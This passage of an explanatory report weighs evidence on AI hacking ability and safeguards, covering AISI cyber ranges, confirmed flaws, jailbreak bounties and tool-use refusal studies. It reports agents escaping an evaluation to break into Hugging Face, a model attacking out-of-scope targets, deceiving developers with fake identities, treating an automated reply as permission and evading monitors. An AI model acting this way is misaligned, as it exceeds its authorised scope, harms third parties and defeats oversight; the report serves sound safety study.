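With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. The later version's success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that it had improved.

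"Cooling Tower" also bears on Schneier and Lie's prediction, because it simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The early version's failure is little evidence for the prediction, because AISI says the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment. In AISI's later tests, the newer version completed the attack. That is a reason to doubt that industrial software will stay out of reach, although one simulated plant can't show how a model would cope with the many unusual systems in real ones.

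AISI doesn't sell the model, and an attack on a range counts only if it works, so these results are strong evidence against the view that Mythos Preview is mostly marketing. But the ranges are easier than a real company's network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and much of the usual security software is missing. Setting off an alarm has no consequences, whereas on a real network it may stop the attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI is now building ranges with active defences.

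AISI's results can also differ from what a customer would see. In an account of a later test, AISI explains that it can switch off the developers' classifiers as a trusted partner to measure the underlying model.

AISI has tried models on one defended system, a staging copy of its own research platform. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for mistakes in the platform's setup. They found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Models can therefore help find weaknesses in a system that professionals have already tried to secure. But AISI's own security staff ran the search, so the exercise doesn't show whether a model could have broken in from outside.

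### Flaws that software makers confirm

The people who maintain a program can also check a developer's claims, because they have to decide whether a reported flaw is real before fixing it. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and that an attacker could combine them to escape V8's sandbox. Google fixed a flaw that OpenAI had reported and gave it the number CVE-2026-15903 in the CVE Program, an international catalogue of public flaws.

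This flaw, in one of the most closely examined programs in the world, is publicly documented. In the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-15903* (2026), published on 20 July, Google rates it as high severity and confirms that a malicious web page could use it to run code of the attacker's choosing "inside a sandbox".

The record doesn't name GPT-5.6-Cyber or any other finder. We have only OpenAI's word for what the model did, how much its researchers helped, and how many searches found nothing. The record doesn't show that anyone could have used the flaw to take over a person's computer, because code running inside a sandbox would still have to escape it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw, and SecurityWeek noted that Google hadn't mentioned any either.

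In the same announcement, OpenAI claims more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel, three critical ones in a popular database and at least five in a mobile operating system. It doesn't name the products or give CVE numbers. For now, outsiders can't check these claims any better than they can check the thousands of flaws Anthropic claims. Anthropic also has some confirmed cases, including the FreeBSD flaw, which is public as CVE-2026-4747.

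Maintainers have reached different conclusions about how well Mythos Preview finds software flaws. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Mozilla thought it was as good as elite human researchers. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But several AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find.

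Epoch AI also counted severe flaws reported by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 average in April and 262% more in May. Mythos Preview may account for part of this rise, but Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The security company AISLE claims even small public models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised.

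### Benchmarks that run the exploit

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large improvement at writing exploits, but that its advantage at finding software flaws was uncertain and might mostly be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

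Epoch AI is independent of the developers, but many of the scores it combined are not. For example, Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview did far better than any other model on the leaderboard. Anthropic gave the results and full transcripts to the ExploitBench team, which verified them. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic made up or misread the scores, though it chose when and how to run the tests.

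Most of these benchmarks use flaws that people had already found and fixed, so a model might have memorized a published exploit. Anthropic addressed this with a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. It chose 12 attacks that became public after the training data of every tested model ended. Given eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview was the only model to steal simulated funds from all 12 contracts.

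Benchmarks are still a poor guide to attacks on defended targets. The main ExploitGym results come from tests with important defences switched off. ExploitBench leaves V8's defences on, but the test ends when the model controls V8, before the model has to deal with the rest of the browser or with people looking for intruders. In simulated attacks on smart contracts, there is no security team to notice a failed attempt and change the code before the next one.

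Together with AISI's results, these scores are strong evidence against the view that Mythos Preview is an ordinary model with good publicity. Sceptics have better grounds to question the thousands of severe flaws, which nobody outside Anthropic could confirm in April, and how often the model would get into an actively defended network.

### An order of evidence

An outsider who hears that a model can hack can ask what the claim rests on. From weakest to strongest:

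1. The model answered, and nobody ran the code. The answer shows only that the model was willing.
2. A person or another model read the answer and found it specific and convincing. This rules out empty answers but not broken ones.
3. The developer reports successes without details that others can check. Its staff may well have run the exploits, but outsiders have to trust them about the results and about how many attempts failed.
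4. The developer ran a test in which a program checks each exploit, and it published the conditions. The result is stronger if the test's authors have checked the transcripts, and if the flaws are too recent for the model to remember.
5. The software's maintainers confirmed a flaw and fixed it. The flaw is then beyond reasonable doubt, but the model's share of the work may not be.
6. Testers who don't profit from the model ran it themselves, several times, and reported the failures as well as the successes. Their result applies to targets with similar defences.
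7. Independent investigators established that a model, without expert help, got into a working system whose owners were defending it. Real incidents can provide such evidence. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its models exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A single break-in shows that a model can succeed against a real company, but it takes repeated trials to find out how often.

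## What a refusal shows about safety

A person who asks a chat assistant for help breaking into a company, and gets a refusal, may decide that the assistant is safe. "Safe" could mean several things here:

- The product declines harmful requests that people make in the ordinary way.
- Its safeguards hold up against people who work hard to get around them.
- The model does not take harmful actions itself when it works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools.

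A refusal in chat is direct evidence only that the product declines ordinary requests. The person with the zero-day didn't try to get around the refusal or give the model a task to carry out on its own, so the reply is very little evidence of how the model would respond to determined misuse or behave as an agent.

### Ordinary harmful requests

A single refusal is weak evidence even about ordinary requests, because a product that declined only half of them would still produce many refusals. Developers measure the rate over many requests. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic sent it harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy, and counted how often the reply gave no help with the harm. Fable 5 passed on 96.94% of requests through the API with no system prompt, and on 98.51% in the Claude app. Replies that steered the user towards something safer also passed, so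 these aren't quite refusal rates.

The app's instructions seem to reduce harmful help. About one request in 33 got harmful help through the API, compared with about one in 67 in the app. Fable 5's extra classifiers made no measurable difference on this test. Mythos 5, which has the same weights but ran without those classifiers, passed on 97.09% of requests through the API, within the margin of error of Fable 5's result. This makes sense because the classifiers cover only a few subjects, such as hacking and biology, while the test covers many others. On most subjects, then, nearly all the protection comes from trained refusals.

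A product could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so Anthropic also sent requests that sounded sensitive but were fine to answer. Fable 5 wrongly declined 0.01% of them through the API and 0.49% in the app. Together, these results are good evidence that Fable 5 declines most harmful requests that people make openly.

Each of those requests was a single message, but people can also split a harmful project into parts that look harmless. In one of Anthropic's longer tests, a simulated user asked for the pieces of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already produced.

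### Determined misuse

Anthropic distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which get the model to do one forbidden task, from universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all of them. Universal jailbreaks are more dangerous because an attacker doesn't need to start again for each task. Before launch, several outside groups tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, though many of them tested a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

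| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, on Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Got answers to single hacking questions within hours, and later some multi-step attacks, but could not reliably complete long tasks |
| Public bug bounty, on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak and two task-specific ones, both on simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
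| Trajectory Labs, on Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier method, and about five more on another | Exploited a Firefox flaw and did several simpler tasks, but found no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | Could not get the model to create ransomware |
| An unnamed partner, on Fable 5 | 30 jailbreaks that were already public | Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests |

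Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The results support both parts of that statement and show how much the outcome depends on the attacker. The unnamed partner got nothing with public jailbreaks, while AISI developed its own and had answers within hours. A product that resists every known jailbreak may therefore still fail against someone who can develop a new one.

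The bug bounties probably make the safeguards look somewhat stronger than they are. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. The success rate of two in 100,000 attempts also understates the risk, because an attacker can reuse or share a jailbreak that works. AISI's results were interim. Its testers were still extending their attack when Fable 5 came out, and they warned against using the time they had spent to compare Fable 5 with other models.

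Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and says it will update them quickly if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Soon after the launch, as SecurityWeek reported, Anthropic disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken Fable 5. Such disputes are hard to settle partly because "jailbroken" can mean many things. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, noting that some unlock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful answers. It also invited security researchers to submit the jailbreaks they find.

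All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model, because people who download a model's published weights can remove its refusals.

### Giving the model tools

A model with tools can send an email or change a file, so a harmful reply can be an action instead of text. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse the same harmful requests as often with tools as without them. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that come with the software functions an agent needs to carry them out.

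Rodríguez and colleagues kept each request the same and changed the instructions and tools around it. In the chat version, the model had no tools and answered in ordinary text. Another version added a system prompt that encouraged tool use but still provided no tools. In two more, the model could see the tools but had instructions to answer in English, and one of these also dropped the system prompt's instruction to call a tool. In the last version, the model had the tools and instructions to carry out the request. They wrote each set of instructions in three ways and averaged the results.

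The eight models all have public weights and between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often they refused. The middle column is for the version without the instruction to call a tool.

| Model | Chat | Tools visible, told to answer in English | Tools available, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
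| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Every model refused less often when it had tools and instructions to act. The system prompt alone made little consistent difference. Just making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of the full drop, depending on the model. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its refusal rate with tools. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B refused almost equally often in chat, but with tools and instructions to act, Llama refused about 10% of requests and Gemma almost 80%.

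A difference in ability is unlikely to explain the drop in refusals, although the study doesn't fully separate refusal from inability. In chat, a language model judged whether each reply complied. When tools were present, a program checked whether the model had called one of the functions needed for the harmful task. A model that tried to comply but got the function's name wrong would presumably count as refusing, as would one that gave harmful advice in English without calling a function. Both errors would overstate refusals with tools, so the real drop may be larger. The study measures models' propensity to start harmful tasks, and calling the right function doesn't show that they could have finished them.

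Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether the models' activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when tools are available. From the chat prompts, they calculated a direction in the activations that separates the two, much as Son and colleagues did for refusals. When they applied it to the prompts with tools, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one between 76% and 91% of the time, so most of the information about harm was still there. But among requests that scored as equally harmful, the models refused less often with tools, especially when the scores indicated mild harm. Tools seem to change how readily a model turns that information into a refusal.

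Refusals with tools were also easier to break than refusals in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused in both settings and ran an automated attack that alters the prompt a little at a time. Within 40 steps, the attack broke 92% of Qwen3 32B's refusals with tools and 8% of its refusals in chat. Refusals with tools broke more often in all seven models they attacked, though the gap was small for Ministral.

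The models are much weaker than Fable 5 or Astra, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could, so the rates may not apply to current commercial products. However, earlier studies that they cite also found weaker refusals with tools in leading models. In all of these experiments, a user asks for something harmful. A model could refuse every such request and still cause harm while doing a legitimate task.

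### Attacks that nobody requested

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which models write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI's public products refuse nearly all advanced hacking requests.

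Those refusals didn't protect Hugging Face, because nobody had asked the agents to attack it. The agents had a permitted task, to write exploits for a test, and they caused the harm while carrying it out. A model trained to detect harmful requests may not flag such a task.

The agents were also working without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI says its later tests suggest that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the break-in. If so, the incident is much better evidence about the models themselves than about what the public products would have done. It also shows that a company's safeguards protect people only where the company uses them.

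OpenAI then built a test based on the incident by adding "honeypots", decoy targets in the surrounding security systems, to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. The test checked whether a model would attack the decoys instead of solving its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra, which had no part in the July incident, never tried and still solved some of the tasks properly.

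AISI got a very different result when it tested Astra for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The tests were simulations run before Astra's public release, with the cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

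Help Net Security reports that AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often requested permission first, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply instructed Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

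OpenAI's tests and AISI's simulations rank the same two models in opposite orders:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak requests for hacking that the model refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Honeypot tests in which it tried to attack a decoy | 56% | 0% |
| AISI simulations in which it completed an unrequested attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looked like the safer agent when judged by refusals, but AISI's simulations showed otherwise. Ability may explain part of this, since completing a supply-chain attack takes hacking skill and Sol may have started some that it couldn't finish. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often overall, so ability may not explain all of it. The honeypots may also make Astra look safer than it is. OpenAI says it built lessons from the July incident into Astra's safeguards, including training the model to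 respect safety restrictions, and such training should help on a test modelled on that incident. AISI similarly notes that its own methods draw on earlier incidents and could miss kinds of failure that no model has shown before.

AISI's main reservation about its figures is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation. A model might attack more freely if it worked out that the victims weren't real, or behave better if it suspected a test. AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

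In other incidents in 2026, models attacked real organisations. Anthropic found four such incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, all in evaluations that the same outside partner had built. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The models may have believed their targets were imaginary, so these incidents are weaker evidence that they are willing to harm real people.

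In one of AISI's tests, agents took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI says the test compared two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack. OpenAI reports that Sol took two unsanctioned actions. AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. The instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

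These cases differ from consumer chat in three ways. Some of the models were early versions that the public never used. The agents had hacking tools, many steps to work with and, usually, instructions to attack something. The testers had also switched off safeguards that public products have. The 29.2% rate therefore doesn't measure how likely ChatGPT is to attack somebody during ordinary use, such as helping with an essay.

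Evidence from more ordinary work shows much lower rates. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took unsanctioned actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and that these were meant to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of the model's own. That could still mean almost 100 such actions per million completions, most of them presumably minor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results come from the developers and depend on monitoring that can miss things. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when testers instruct it to.

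### What refusals are good for

Refusals still prevent some harm. Many people who might misuse a chat assistant are curious, angry or looking for easy money, and have neither the skill nor the patience to get around a refusal. It is hard to measure how many give up, since people who stop asking leave little evidence of what they would have done. But a model that wrote a working exploit for anyone who asked would make attacks easier for people who couldn't write one themselves.

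Refusals and classifiers make more determined people work harder. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. Needing several hours of expert work would hinder a petty criminal much more than a government.

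The delay also gives the developer time to react. Someone who needs hundreds of attempts to find a jailbreak leaves a record of them, and the developer can close the account or fix the weakness. If an attacker gets past the model's refusals, a classifier or later check may still catch them.

Layers like these can be much stronger together than alone. Astra's refusals stopped 91.5% of OpenAI's jailbreak requests and let 8.5% through. If, for illustration, a classifier stopped 90% of the rest, only 0.85% of the original requests would succeed. That estimate is too optimistic if the same trick tends to defeat both layers. If the classifier stopped only half of the requests that got past the model, 4.25% of the original requests would succeed.

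Broad safeguards can also let a company release a model sooner. Anthropic says it released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier while its researchers worked on a more precise one, and that waiting for the more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. But broad safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask, as the student defenders found.

An attacker who meets a refusal can switch to another model, but that model may be less capable. AISI compared the hacking skills of leading models and found that two recent models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as restricted models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, safeguards on the best models keep their newest abilities from most attackers for several months. Defenders can use the same models during that time to find and fix flaws, though they will have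 less time if the gap shrinks.

### Why developers test ability and safeguards separately

A developer can argue that its model is safe because it isn't able to cause serious harm, or because safeguards will stop it from doing so. AISI calls a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting a "safety case". In 2024 it released a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive hacking skills, and in 2025 it released an example argument based on safeguards against misuse.

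Showing that a model can't do a task requires different evidence from showing that its safeguards work. To show inability, testers have to remove the safeguards and try hard to get the model to succeed. They test the safeguards by leaving them on and trying to break them, preferably with tasks that the model can do. Anthropic did both, testing for inability with Mythos 5 and testing safeguards mainly with Fable 5.

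Mistaking the effect of a safeguard for a limit of the model can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a company tests a model with its classifiers on, sees no exploits, and reports that the model can't write them. A year later, somebody reads the report, decides that the classifiers are blocking customers for no reason, and turns them off. Users can now get exploits from the model, because only the classifiers had been stopping it.

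A developer can also use the results to judge how strong its safeguards need to be. A model that is weak at hacking may do little damage even with poor safeguards, but a very capable one needs safeguards that rarely fail. OpenAI treats misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model as separate dangers. A refusal can stop a criminal who asks for an exploit, but an agent that acts outside its assigned task needs other protections, such as isolation from the internet and monitoring that can halt its work. OpenAI applies these protections during development as well as after release, because a model can cause harm before customers use it.

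A model can become safer in some of these ways and less safe in others, so a single verdict of "safer" or "more dangerous" would hide at least one of the changes. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at hacking, harder to jailbreak and more likely to stay within its authorised scope. It is also harder to monitor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

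In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost $168. AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the test. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attacks. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

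According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards. This reasonably answers the worry that any ChatGPT user can now break into a company. It doesn't contradict AISI, which was measuring what the model can do without those safeguards.

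According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but still advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A company defending its network can't assume that every attacker will use a model that refuses.
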